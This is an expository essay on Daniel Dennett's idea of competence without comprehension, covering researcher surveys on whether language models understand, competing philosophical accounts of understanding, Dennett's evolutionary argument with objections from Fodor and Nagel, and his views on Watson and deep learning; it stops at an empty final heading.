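# Competence without comprehension: Dennett's argument and whether learned systems understand what they do

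## What it means to say that a machine understands

"Competence without comprehension" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase for doing something well without understanding what one is doing or why it works. A bacterium that swims towards food does this, and so does a pocket calculator. Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, traced the idea to Charles Darwin and the mathematician Alan Turing, and argued that understanding grows out of such abilities. The phrase now comes up in arguments about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems write essays and software, translate, and answer exam questions, often better than most people. Well-informed people disagree about whether the models understand any of it.

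The question of whether a machine can understand predates computers. As Millière and Buckner (2026) recall in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), Ada Lovelace's 1843 remarks on what would later become computers suggest that she too would have said no. The philosopher John Searle did say no in 1980. Language models now do roughly what Descartes ruled out, but whether they understand is still disputed.

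In May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds such systems, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. They asked whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, rising to 67% for a model that could also learn from images or other sensory data. The question was about what some model could do in principle, so agreeing did not mean believing that any existing system understood language. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should use. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cited the 51%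 figure as a sign of a stark division. They gave the number of respondents as 480, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues.

A later poll, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 303 researchers in several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% ticked language understanding as something that current systems lack, though only about 29% would call those systems intelligent. Højer and colleagues read the 36% as a change since 2022. It may be one, but the earlier poll put a different question to a different sample. Leaving a box unticked is also weak evidence that a respondent thinks current systems have that feature, since 47% did not tick embodiment either, and ChatGPT has no body.

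Much of the disagreement over whether machines understand is about what "understand" means. Philosophers often start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together, and that understanding comes in degrees. According to *Machine understanding* (2026), a review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues that draws on philosophy, cognitive science and computer science, there is little agreement beyond this. The philosopher James Woodward ties the "seeing" to an ability to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?". Others think that some understanding requires conscious imagination. For example, anyone can repeat that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, but picturing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn gives a person a sense of the difference that the number does not. Millière and Buckner add that researchers bring unstated assumptions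 about meaning and representation to the evidence, so two knowledgeable people can study the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

### How a learned system gets its abilities

A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. Text enters as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer revises these lists using the others, so that the list for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" comes to include information about "class". The network then produces a probability for every token that might come next. To write text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the string and runs the network again. Nobody writes rules for grammar or geography into the network. Its response to an input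 depends on its wiring and its weights.

Training sets the weights by feeding the network a stretch of real text, comparing its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusting the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After "To be or not to", for example, the token is "be". Repeating this over trillions of words from websites, books and program code produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked. Many also train it by trial and error on tasks such as mathematics and programming, adjusting the weights to favour whatever led to a correct result.

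It is a mistake to conclude that a system cannot reason or understand because it only predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out the later training and assumes that the goal that shaped a system fully describes what the system does. By the same logic, animals could do nothing except leave offspring, because natural selection shaped them for that. Training a system to predict the next word doesn't prove that it understands, either. Some impressive abilities have mundane explanations in the data. For example, it is not very surprising that a model produces plausible chess moves when its training text contains thousands of chess games.

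### Two meanings of competence

In Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension," competence means a reliable ability to do something well, whatever produces it. Bacteria and trees have plenty of competence but no comprehension, according to a review of his work in The New York Review of Books.

Linguists use "competence" to mean something close to the reverse of what Dennett means. Noam Chomsky separated competence, which is what a speaker can do under favourable conditions, from performance, which is what the speaker actually does when tiredness, noise and other factors interfere. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives an extreme example, in which a reader whose view of the page is blocked cannot read it, though her capacity to read is intact. Competence in this sense underlies behaviour, which is only a clue to it. Dennett's competence is much nearer to what a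 linguist would call dependably good performance, and his comprehension is nearer to the linguist's competence, a kind of inner mastery.

Linguists and Dennett use the word "competence" differently, so they would describe the same experiment differently. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. One item gave the argument that felons should be able to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose which of two statements was consistent with that argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. A research group noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the right answer. When the researchers altered the test to remove such cues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing, as Mitchell and Krakauer recount. A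 linguist would call this performance without competence, while in Dennett's terms BERT had a reliable competence at a task much narrower than reasoning about arguments.

Failures can also mislead. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* discusses work by Hu and Frank, who showed that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities.

### A relation between a system and a target

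The question "Do language models understand language?" doesn't specify which system or what kind of language ability it is about. Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, and they want people to specify both before they argue. S could be language models as a class, one particular trained model, that model with internet access, or the model together with the person prompting it. T could be the meanings of words, English syntax or logic problems. A model might fail at logic problems alone but solve them when a patient human guides each step, in which case the pair has a better claim to understanding than the model does. The kind of understanding may also vary with T, since understanding a programming language and understanding a person are perhaps different sorts of achievement.

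For the relation itself they offer two core accounts. On an ability account, to understand T is to be able to do the right range of things with it, such as making predictions or answering what-if questions. On an inner-structure account, to understand T is to have the right representations or procedures inside. (Their own term is "model-based", which is awkward in a field where people also call the systems models.)

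Either account can add requirements. If causal history matters, the ability or the inner structure must have come from T in the right way. Suppose an image classifier puts certain pictures into "class 949". On this view, class 949 is the class of strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. If experience matters, the system also needs certain feelings or conscious states. The philosopher Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who says to her daughter, aged 13, "You don't know what love is." Her point isn't about the meaning of a word.

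These demands can conflict in practice. A developer who trains a system on machine-generated text may improve its performance while weakening its causal link to the things the text describes. Chen and colleagues do not say which account is correct, and they allow that "understand" may have several legitimate senses.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Their main example is a pair of imaginary programs that predict how far an object has fallen after a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table of observations: so far after 1 second, so far after 2, and so on. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws as

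d = 0.5 × g × t²

where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For t = 2 the formula gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 4 = 19.6 metres. It ignores air friction, so it can be somewhat off for real objects, whereas the observations in the table already include the effect of friction. On a certain test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. (The numbers are inventions for the sake of the example.) Two scientists accept all of these facts and still disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP for its score. Dr Decode picks EQUATION, because its internal workings capture something about the process that produces the data.

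Dr Decode is right if an inner-structure account is right. EQUATION explicitly represents distance as depending on the square of time, while LOOK-UP at best represents this implicitly, spread over its entries. This difference remains even where the two programs give identical answers. Critics of such accounts worry that a system could contain the right structure without that structure guiding what it does. Suppose brain researchers found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the neurons of someone who regularly misapplied it. Few people would say that person understood the law.

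On an ability account, the verdict depends on which ability counts. LOOK-UP does better if the ability is scoring well on the test. But the table has no entry for 2.5 seconds, so LOOK-UP fails there, while EQUATION returns 30.6 metres. Anyone who thinks that understanding involves coping with new cases can therefore prefer EQUATION without looking inside it. Woodward's what-if questions also favour EQUATION, because for the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the formula needs one new number and the table needs a new set of measurements. It is harder to say how much ability EQUATION has shown. Predicting well for objects in a vacuum is not enough to show an understanding of falling objects in general, which include feathers and parachutists slowed by air.

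The programs' causal histories complicate the comparison. If LOOK-UP's entries come from real measurements, they connect it directly to particular objects falling through air. It might then understand how those objects fall, but claiming that it understands gravity would go too far. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION came from, although its formula is good evidence that measurements shaped it at some point. Chen and colleagues suggest that people whose intuitions about the two programs clash may be assuming different histories. Requiring experience for understanding doesn't obviously distinguish the programs, since there is no reason to think that either one feels anything.

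LOOK-UP works like a small version of Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by finding stored replies. Language models are not literally machines of this kind, though sceptics often suspect they are something similar. Models do memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner point to evidence that they also produce text absent from their training data and that their capacity to memorise has limits. Sceptics can still suspect that models succeed on cases close to their training examples and become unreliable on less similar ones.

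### What constitutes understanding and what is evidence for it

More tests would not settle the disagreement between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, because they differ over what a test score is. Dr Benchmark takes a good score to be at least part of what understanding consists in, while Dr Decode takes it to be a sign of something else, and possibly a misleading one. This distinction between constituting understanding and being evidence for it is the most useful part of the review by Chen and colleagues, because the same finding can play either role, depending on the account. Scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, could constitute understanding on an ability account but can only be indirect evidence on an inner-structure account. The reverse is true of findings about a network's internal workings. On an ability account, they matter because they give grounds for expecting the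 network to succeed on questions that nobody has asked yet.

Few researchers treat a benchmark score as the whole of understanding, even when they talk as if it were. They treat the questions as a sample of some wider ability, and whether the sample is fair depends on how the system came to do well on it. When a developer optimises a system for one benchmark, the score rises but becomes weaker evidence of the wider ability.

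A high score on a law exam is good evidence that a human candidate understands the law, because people who can answer the questions have usually also acquired the relevant knowledge, had some relevant experience and learned to apply the rules to new facts. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could score within the top 10% on the bar exam that American lawyers take before they may practise. The same background cannot be assumed for a language model. Its high score might still indicate legal understanding, but that would need a separate argument.

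Chen and colleagues leave open how much the two core accounts still differ once someone designs a demanding test. To check whether EQUATION can handle new cases, a tester will vary the time and perhaps the strength of gravity, but not the colour of the object. In choosing what to vary, the tester already assumes something about what falling depends on, and Dr Decode is looking for the same dependence inside the program.

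## Dennett's argument that competence comes before comprehension

In 1868 Robert Beverly MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, published a summary of the theory of evolution that he thought was damning. He complained that if Darwin was right, something could make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how to make it. MacKenzie called this a "strange inversion of reasoning" because it gave Absolute Ignorance the credit he thought belonged to Absolute Wisdom. Dennett thought the summary was accurate and Darwin was right, and he borrowed MacKenzie's phrase for the title of his 2009 paper.

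Before Darwin, most people assumed that a maker has to be more impressive than what it makes. They believed that God had made everything, from human beings down to ants and raindrops. Dennett calls this the trickle-down theory of creation and Darwin's alternative the bubble-up theory. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the traits that helped their parents reproduce. Over many generations, this process, called natural selection, produces eyes and wings without any understanding of what they are for.

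Turing took a parallel step in 1936, when "computer" was still a job title and thousands of clerks worked out tables for navigation, gunnery and engineering. The clerks knew what arithmetic was, but Turing saw that the work didn't require it. He argued that what a clerk does at any moment depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's "state of mind", and that a step that still calls for judgement can be broken into smaller steps that don't. Dennett's 2012 essay *‘A Perfect and Beautiful Machine’* gives the example of telling a row of eleven nines from a row of ten, which a person may struggle to do at a glance. A machine can do it by crossing one digit off each row until one row runs out. No single crossing-off takes any knowledge of numbers, so a machine that works this way can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

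Dennett (2018), in *Comment on Schliesser*, called Darwin's inversion and Turing's a pair of sibling species. Evolution had no designer, but Turing and later programmers understood very well what their machines were for, so competence in computers seems to start with an intelligent designer. The physicist Roger Penrose had a related doubt about how natural selection could produce algorithms able to judge, as people consciously do, whether other algorithms are valid. Dennett answers that Turing was a product of natural selection, so his understanding came late in a bottom-up process and did not start it. He adds that a machine can learn, as Turing pointed out in 1950, and may end up far beyond what its designer put in. The first part of this answer assumes that natural selection can account for a mind like Turing's, which Penrose doubted, so it shows that Dennett's view is consistent but gives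 Penrose no new reason to accept it.

Dennett also has a theory about why both inversions seem so wrong. Parents send children to school, and frown on rote learning, because they expect competence to come from comprehension. He grants that this expectation is almost always right for human beings, but thinks it is a mistake to suppose that all competence must come about this way.

### Reasons that nobody has in mind

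The larva of the caddis fly catches its food in the water with a sieve that looks remarkably like a lobster trap. Both have their shape for good reasons. People have thought about the reasons for the trap, discussed them and written them down in a patent application. Nobody had the reasons for the sieve in mind when caddis flies began to build it. The larva's brain did not represent them, and natural selection has no mind in which to represent them. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. It is a reason why a trait or behaviour is good, and it can exist without anyone, including the trait's owner, having represented it.

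Dennett's most vivid example is the cuckoo chick. It hatches in the nest of another species and pushes the host's eggs over the side, so the foster parents bring all their food to the cuckoo. The chick benefits from following this routine without needing to understand the reason for it.

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), his last long treatment of the subject, Dennett adds the example of the automatic lift. Human operators once ran lifts, following rules about which calls to answer and how many passengers to let in. Engineers later built control systems that do the same job. A modern lift will not move with its doors open, for a good reason that the engineers understood but the lift does not. The cuckoo chick also does not understand the reasons for what it does, though no engineer designed it.

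Dennett distinguishes two senses of "why", one about how something came about and the other about what it is for. A complete history of caddis flies would answer only the first question. It has almost nothing in common with the history of lobster fishing, yet the sieve and the trap share the problem of holding on to food in moving water and the features that solve it. A biologist who knows what the sieve is for can also predict which changes to its mesh would leave the larva hungry. That seems enough to justify adding such reasons to the causal story, provided that nobody treats them as extra causes.

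Termites show competence without comprehension on a larger scale. A termite mound can look much like the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. In an interview excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, Dennett says that Gaudí planned his building in advance and directed the work from the top, whereas no termite has a plan of the mound. He asks how humans got from the termites' way of building to Gaudí's. The question is harder than it looks, because Gaudí's brain was itself rather like a termite colony. It had roughly 100 billion nerve cells, and Downes (2014), in *Daniel C. Dennett*, quotes Dennett's remark that each one is "dumber than a termite".

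### How parts that understand nothing can add up to something that does

An old explanation of understanding holds that a person understands a sentence because something inside the head reads it. This leads to an infinite regress, because the inner reader must also understand the sentence and so needs a reader of its own. Dennett avoids the regress by requiring each inner agent to be less capable than the whole it helps to explain. A capable system then breaks down into less capable ones, and these break down further, until the parts have jobs so simple that a plain mechanism can do them. Dennett (1996), in *Kinds of Minds*, describes the cells at the edge of the nervous system in this way. Each cell only detects whether its own signal is arriving now and reacts if it is. No central reader in the brain receives the results.

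The process also ends in the other direction. To make a straight ruler, a toolmaker needs an existing straight edge, which somebody also had to make. That chain has a beginning because nobody needed a perfect tool to make a better one. The first straightedges were crude, and each generation of tools made a slightly better one possible. By the 1960s, the errors in a precision gauge were visible only in a trace magnified a million times. Dennett uses the example to show how people improved their methods of finding things out, but it also fits understanding in general.

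Dennett says that the levels in between "sorta" understand, and he means the word seriously. A computer's processor does not know what addition is, but it reliably adds when it receives the command to add, so it sorta understands the command. The operating system, a few levels up, sorta understands that it is correcting errors. A chess program sorta understands that its queen is in danger. At every level, an engineer keeps track of what a component consists of and what it does. Once the component does its job well enough, the engineer at the next level can use it as a building block and ignore how it works.

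People sorta understand things too. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" understands some of the sentence but misses a good deal of it, and Dennett says he understands E=mc² in the same partial way. He concludes that no principled line marks where true comprehension begins. He compares this with the history of species. Before there were dogs there were sorta dogs, and there was never a first dog born to parents of another species.

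Some philosophers reply that there are no halfway cases, because a creature either has a belief or lacks it. Dennett addressed this reply in a 2009 paper, while arguing against the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Plantinga held that if evolution is true and nothing exists beyond nature, then human reasoning is probably unreliable, and so nobody should trust the reasoning that led to belief in evolution. Dennett answered that animals whose senses mislead them tend to fare badly, and that researchers have measured how well eagles see and owls hear without relying on any theory of how those senses arose. A critic might accept this and still deny that there is any gradual route from good eyes to a mind. Dennett responded by pointing to computers, which already perform many tasks of discrimination, prediction and analysis. He wrote that people may insist this is competence without any comprehension,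 but that this becomes less persuasive as the competence grows. He also asked why comprehension should be the one exception when everything else that living things do depends on proteins and other parts that are not alive.

The second point is a reasonable argument from a long record of success in biology, although that record cannot rule out an exception. The first point is weaker because it is about how a denial sounds, and people are easily impressed. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett warned that quick, lifelike behaviour can lead observers to see more understanding than is there, and the 2017 book contains the rule that one should not attribute comprehension where one can explain a competence without it.

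That rule presumably applies to whole patterns of behaviour, not to nerve cells. On Dennett's own account, a complete description of Gaudí's nerve cells would never mention comprehension, so applying the rule to them would imply that Gaudí understood nothing about churches. We can make sense of the cuckoo chick's routine without supposing that the chick knows what the pushing is for. But to make sense of Gaudí's ability to revise his plans according to what a column had to support, we have to suppose that he knew what columns were for.

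### Four grades of creature

Dennett describes the evolution from bacteria to people as a tower with four floors, a scheme he calls "outrageously oversimplified". The floors do not correspond to dates or to neat groups of species. On every floor, something produces candidates and something tests them. The floors differ in what the candidates are and what happens to the ones that fail.

Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes produce organisms with various designs, which are tested in the world, and organisms with bad designs die. A purely Darwinian creature can do only what it could do from birth.

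Skinnerian creatures, which Dennett named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, can also adjust their behaviour during their lives. They try one action after another and become more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. This works only if their inborn sense of what is rewarding is sound. An animal that found poison rewarding would quickly learn to eat it, and would die. Dennett thought that psychologists had come to underrate this sort of learning. He cited the simple neural networks of his day, which began with more or less random connections and became surprisingly capable as experience adjusted them. The drawback of learning by trial and error is that an early mistake can be fatal.

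Popperian creatures test some of their actions internally before trying them in the world. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this lets our hypotheses die in our stead. The test requires a filter inside the animal that carries information about the outside world, or it would do no better than chance. The filter does not have to be a miniature copy of the world. A pilot can learn what to do in an emergency from a book, though less well than from a flight simulator.

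A filter can be a feeling. Infants who have just learned to crawl will not venture onto a sheet of glass over a drop, even though they have never fallen and their mothers are calling from the other side. A rat that eats an unfamiliar food and is then made sick by a drug an experimenter injects avoids that food afterwards. Both filters are imperfect, since the glass would have held the infant and the food was harmless. Neither the infant nor the rat needs to know why the filter is there, so creatures on this floor can still rely on free-floating rationales.

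In the 1930s and 1940s, behaviourists, who hoped to explain all learning by reward, found evidence against their theory. Rats that had wandered through an empty maze later found food there much faster than rats new to the maze. They had learned the layout without being rewarded. Dennett took this and similar work to show that a great many animals are Popperian, including birds, fish and even some invertebrates. He thought that any merely Skinnerian creature would probably be something like a sea slug.

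The fourth grade, Gregorian creatures, is named after the psychologist Richard Gregory. These creatures equip themselves with tools that others have designed and tested, which can be objects, such as maps and microscopes, or methods, such as long division. Gregory observed that a pair of scissors is a product of intelligence and also gives intelligence to its user, who can now do what somebody else worked out how to do. As far as anyone knows, only humans equip themselves this way on any scale. Chimpanzees pass on a few traditions, such as fishing for termites and cracking nuts, but Dennett notes that these do not build on one another as human culture does.

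### Words and other thinking tools

Dennett considers words the most important of the tools because they make it possible to pass on all the others. Each language has a small stock of distinct sounds that make up its words, and listeners automatically correct for accent, mumbling or a lisp, so they hear "tomayto" and "tomahto" as the same word. Words therefore stay accurate as they pass through long chains of people. Dennett also points out that the people in the chain need not understand what they are repeating, so language can spread competence ahead of comprehension. A cook can hand down a recipe, or a sailor a rule about the weather, with little idea of why it works.

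Dennett thinks languages came about in much the same way. He adopted the biologist Richard Dawkins's word "meme" for anything that people copy from one another, such as a word, a game or the habit of wearing a baseball cap backwards. Memes that people copy more often become more common, so culture can develop useful designs that nobody planned. Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds* (2017) reports his guess that language grew out of an inherited tendency to imitate and to make sounds with the mouth, and that the sounds slowly became more systematic. He called the order of these events a wide-open question, and the New York Review of Books notes his admission that much of the story is conjecture. His account describes a possible route from termites to Gaudí, which answers anyone who says there could not be one, but it is much weaker as a history of what happened.

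A person with words can think about reasons, which no termite can do. Biologists sometimes picture the possible designs of an organism as a landscape in which better designs stand higher. Natural selection can only push a species uphill, so the species may end up on a low hill with a much higher one across the valley. A person who can draw or describe the landscape can see the higher hill and accept worse designs for a while to reach it. Dennett calls human beings "the reason representers". They can ask what a thing is for, find a better way to do the same job and explain the improvement to somebody else. They can also find the reasons for the caddis fly's sieve, which existed for millions of years before anyone noticed them.

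Comprehension does contribute to competence once it exists. Gaudí built as he did because he understood what he was building. Dennett argues that this understanding came from many of Gaudí's abilities working together, including many he had acquired from other people, and was not something separate added to them.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

In numbered steps, the argument looks like this:

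1. Natural selection has produced traits that do their jobs well, although selection itself does not represent the reasons why they work and most organisms do not either.
2. A machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.
3. So competence can exist without comprehension.
4. Human beings consist entirely of physical parts, the smallest of which comprehend nothing, and natural selection, learning and culture are responsible for how the parts fit together.
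5. Human beings comprehend some things.
6. So comprehension consists of competences that do not themselves involve comprehension, in the right arrangement.
7. A series of small additions leads from things that comprehend nothing to human beings, and no single addition is the one that brings comprehension.
8. So there is no sharp line between competence with comprehension and competence without it.

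Steps 3, 6 and 8 are separate claims, and people who quote Dennett's phrase often have only one of them in mind. Almost everyone can accept step 3. Descartes accepted it, in effect, since he thought that animals were mindless machines and animals do many things well. He could consistently have rejected step 6, and would have, because he thought that the human mind was not a machine. Step 6 depends on step 4, which is supported by the success of biology in general, not by the examples of cuckoos and calculators.

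Step 8 does not follow from step 6 either. An arch is made only of stones, yet it cannot stand by itself until the last stone is in place. Comprehension might likewise consist of ordinary abilities and still appear all at once, when some particular arrangement of them is complete. Dennett's evidence against this is that there are many halfway cases, such as the child who says that her father is a doctor. These cases show that people understand particular sentences to different degrees. They are weaker evidence that the capacity to understand anything at all comes in degrees, because the child already has that capacity.

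None of the three claims settles whether a given machine comprehends what it does. Competence can occur without comprehension, but this doesn't show that a particular chatbot lacks comprehension. Step 6 doesn't show that a machine does comprehend, since a pocket calculator and a mathematician are both made of parts that comprehend nothing. Step 8 changes the question from whether a machine comprehends to how much it comprehends, but gives no scale for measuring this.

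Dennett's 2017 book describes abilities that build up over time into "ever more competent – and hence comprehending – systems", in a sentence that Philosophy Now's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back by Daniel Dennett* also quotes. The "hence" is questionable if it means that any increase in competence brings comprehension closer. Another million measurements would make the falling-object table LOOK-UP more accurate, but Dr Decode would still say that it understood falling no better than before. Dennett's four grades suggest a more careful version, in which only the competences for testing actions in advance and handling reasons count. Even this version relies on a view of what comprehension is that the two inversions do not establish.

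### Fodor's objection that selection cannot single out a reason

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the argument went wrong at step 1, and explained why in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (London Review of Books, 2007). He accepted that species descend from common ancestors, but doubted that natural selection explains why organisms have the traits they have.

Fodor used the example of polar bears, which are white and also match their surroundings. In the Arctic, bears with one trait have the other, so both traits are linked to the same number of offspring. Fodor argued that there is still a difference between selection for being white and selection for matching, because they imply different things about what would have happened if the surroundings had been orange. An animal breeder can select for one trait and not the other by having that trait in mind, but natural selection has no mind. Harnad,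 in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, sums up this part of the case as the claim that only minds can select, which would make Darwin's comparison with animal breeding misleading.

If Fodor is right, there is no fact about which reason a trait has. That would undermine free-floating rationales, because a rationale is a particular reason. "It pushes out the eggs to get more food" would be just one way people describe the cuckoo chick, no truer than any other description that fits.

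Dennett and Fodor argued about this for years. Fodor claimed that nobody could base a theory of meaning on evolution, because natural selection does not represent anything. Dennett replied in *Granny versus mother nature* (1996) that this missed the beauty of Darwin's idea, which explains how meaning can arise by small steps from things that have none. After the 2007 essay, Dennett sent a letter to the editor, which *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (Leiter, 2007) quotes at length. Part of it concerned spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces left where arches meet under a dome. Biologists use the word for traits that are by-products of other traits. Dennett wrote that there can be no by-products unless natural selection favoured something else for them to be by-products of. Fodor answered that in a church the architect's intentions settle which parts were the purpose of the design and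 which were by-products, and that he was asking what settles it when there is no architect. Fodor had the better of that exchange, because Dennett's remark assumed the distinction Fodor was asking about. Dennett took up the dispute again in *Fun and Games in Fantasyland* (2008), which appeared in the same journal issue as a longer statement of Fodor's case.

A better reply doesn't require an architect. Philosophers of biology often use the example of a child's toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls are green, green balls collect at the bottom, but they get there because they are small. A small red ball would have fallen through too. The toy has no mind, but there is still a fact about which property made the difference. The same is true of bears. If their surroundings turned orange, seals would spot white bears sooner, and those bears would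 go hungry. The answer to Fodor's question about orange surroundings depends on causes like these, so nothing needs to have had that answer in mind.

This reply works when two properties could occur separately and would have different effects if they did. Some properties never occur separately. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, nearly all of which are flies, and it is hard to say whether the snapping is for catching flies, or food, or small dark things that are usually edible. Dennett was content to leave many such questions without an answer. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) thinks he conceded too much. In her view, the uncertainty affects only some details, and most of nature's purposes are definite within fairly narrow limits. She also thinks that facts about what natural selection or learning has designed a thing to do are more basic than the intentional stance,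 Dennett's practice of explaining a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If she is right, the claim that there are reasons in nature has stronger support than Dennett gave it.

Even if Fodor were completely right, much of the argument would survive. A machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is, whether or not he is right about natural selection, so step 2 would still hold, and step 2 is enough for step 3. But Dennett would lose his explanation of how reasons existed before there were minds to think of them. That would be a serious loss, because the positive half of his account describes how creatures gradually came to grasp reasons that were already there.

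### Nagel's objection about consciousness

The philosopher Thomas Nagel reviewed Dennett's 2017 book for the New York Review of Books. He did not dispute the idea of competence without comprehension, and he found it plausible that people digest meals, reach for doorknobs and turn sounds into sentences for reasons that are not their own. But he rejected Dennett's treatment of consciousness.

Dennett holds that every organism lives in a world that contains only what matters to it, such as food, danger and mates. For humans, this world also includes colours, tunes and dollars. He compares it to a computer screen on which a user drags a folder icon. The icon is useful, but nothing inside the machine resembles it. Dennett calls such things user-illusions, and he counts consciousness among them. On his account, when someone looks at the American flag and seems to experience red stripes, there is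 only a process in the brain and a belief about stripes. He considers the inner stripes no more real than Santa Claus, since both are objects of belief.

Nagel objects that an illusion is itself a conscious experience, so nobody can be under the illusion of being conscious. Dennett avoids the contradiction by denying that people have any special authority about their own minds. Nagel thinks this denies something obvious to save a theory. He argues that physics made its great advances after the seventeenth century by leaving the mind out of its subject, so it should be no surprise that physics cannot account for everything. He adds that biology may one day have to include nonphysical factors.

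If Nagel is right, step 4 is false as it stands, because human beings are more than physical parts in an arrangement. That would make step 6 false only if comprehension depended on conscious experience, which Nagel does not argue in the review. Others have thought that it does, and John Searle's case against understanding by computer programs appeals to a person's own awareness of what he understands. But someone could agree with Nagel about the red stripes and still think that Gaudí's understanding of why a column leans consisted of being able to predict what would happen if it stood upright, change the design, and tell a mason why it leans. Nagel suggests that non-physical factors may be necessary to explain consciousness, but he does not say what they would be or how they would affect what anyone understands.

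## What Dennett concluded about learning machines

Dennett thought the machines of his day had much competence but almost no comprehension. He also thought a machine could comprehend in principle, because humans are, as he liked to say, robots made of robots made of robots. He died in April 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared, and most of what he published on artificial intelligence concerns older systems. His verdict may not hold for newer ones, but some of his reasons for it concern abilities that anyone can test for.

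### Brains as a different kind of computer

Throughout his career, Dennett defended the idea that the brain is a computer, but by 2013 he doubted that it was much like the computers people build. In a talk at Oxford that year, he emphasised that the parts of a brain compete. Ordinary software gives every subroutine the processor time and electricity it needs, but neurons have no such guarantee. They descend from single-celled organisms that survived on their own for over a billion years, and a neuron without a function dies. Dennett thought this explained why brains reorganise themselves so readily. When the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich stitched two of a monkey's fingers together for a few weeks, the area of brain devoted to those fingers shrank, and some of its neurons took on other functions.

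Dennett was partly responding to the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. AI researchers usually leave energy supply and self-repair for later. A chess program, for example, gets its power from a wall socket. Deacon argued that postponing these problems produces the wrong architecture from the start, which he called parasitical. Dennett disagreed with Deacon's book but took this argument seriously. He suggested that creative, open-ended intelligence might require a system whose parts struggle to survive.

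Dennett presented this as a guess. Even if he was right about brains, a programmer could simulate the competition on an ordinary chip, so the guess gives no reason to think that computers cannot comprehend. The units in a language model have nothing at stake, yet networks of them now write software and hold conversations. That is good evidence that a lot of competence doesn't require what Dennett called feral neurons, though he could still have said that comprehension does.

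### Watson and post-intelligent design

Dennett thought that human culture had slowly moved from blind copying towards deliberate design. By the 2010s he saw engineers partly reversing this shift as they got results from genetic algorithms, which improve designs by variation and selection, and from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. In a talk excerpted in *dennett on de darwinizing of culture* (2015), he called this the start of an "Age of Post-Intelligent Design". He attributed it to designers having learned to exploit the rule, named after the chemist Leslie Orgel, that evolution is cleverer than you are.

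One of the main examples in chapter 15 of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, "The Age of Post-Intelligent Design", is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. According to The Economist's review of the book, *How humans became intelligent*, Dennett expected computers to keep gaining competence but doubted that they would soon develop genuine comprehension. He thought they lacked the autonomy and social practices that had nurtured it in people. He was more worried that people would overestimate their machines and come to depend on them. In *The Singularity* (2015), he had written that the idea of AI surpassing its creators and taking over had "the earmarks of an urban legend".

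In March 2019 Dennett debated the philosopher David Chalmers in Brooklyn. John Brockman moderated the debate and published it as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019). Dennett said that Watson amounted to "a fraction of one percent" of an intelligent, conscious AI. He said that turning Watson into an autonomous agent would take many person-centuries of work, and that nobody knew how to do it.

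Dennett didn't explain how he arrived at the percentage, and Watson is a poor guide to what came later. Chalmers pointed out in the debate that Watson was basically knowledge engineering, which means giving a program a big database and good ways to retrieve and apply its contents. By 2019 people were excited about machine learning, so Dennett's remarks about deep learning are more relevant to language models than his remarks about Watson. He called deep learning systems "wonderful pattern-finding fabrics" that nobody had yet tailored into anything like an agent with its own goals.

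### Tools and colleagues

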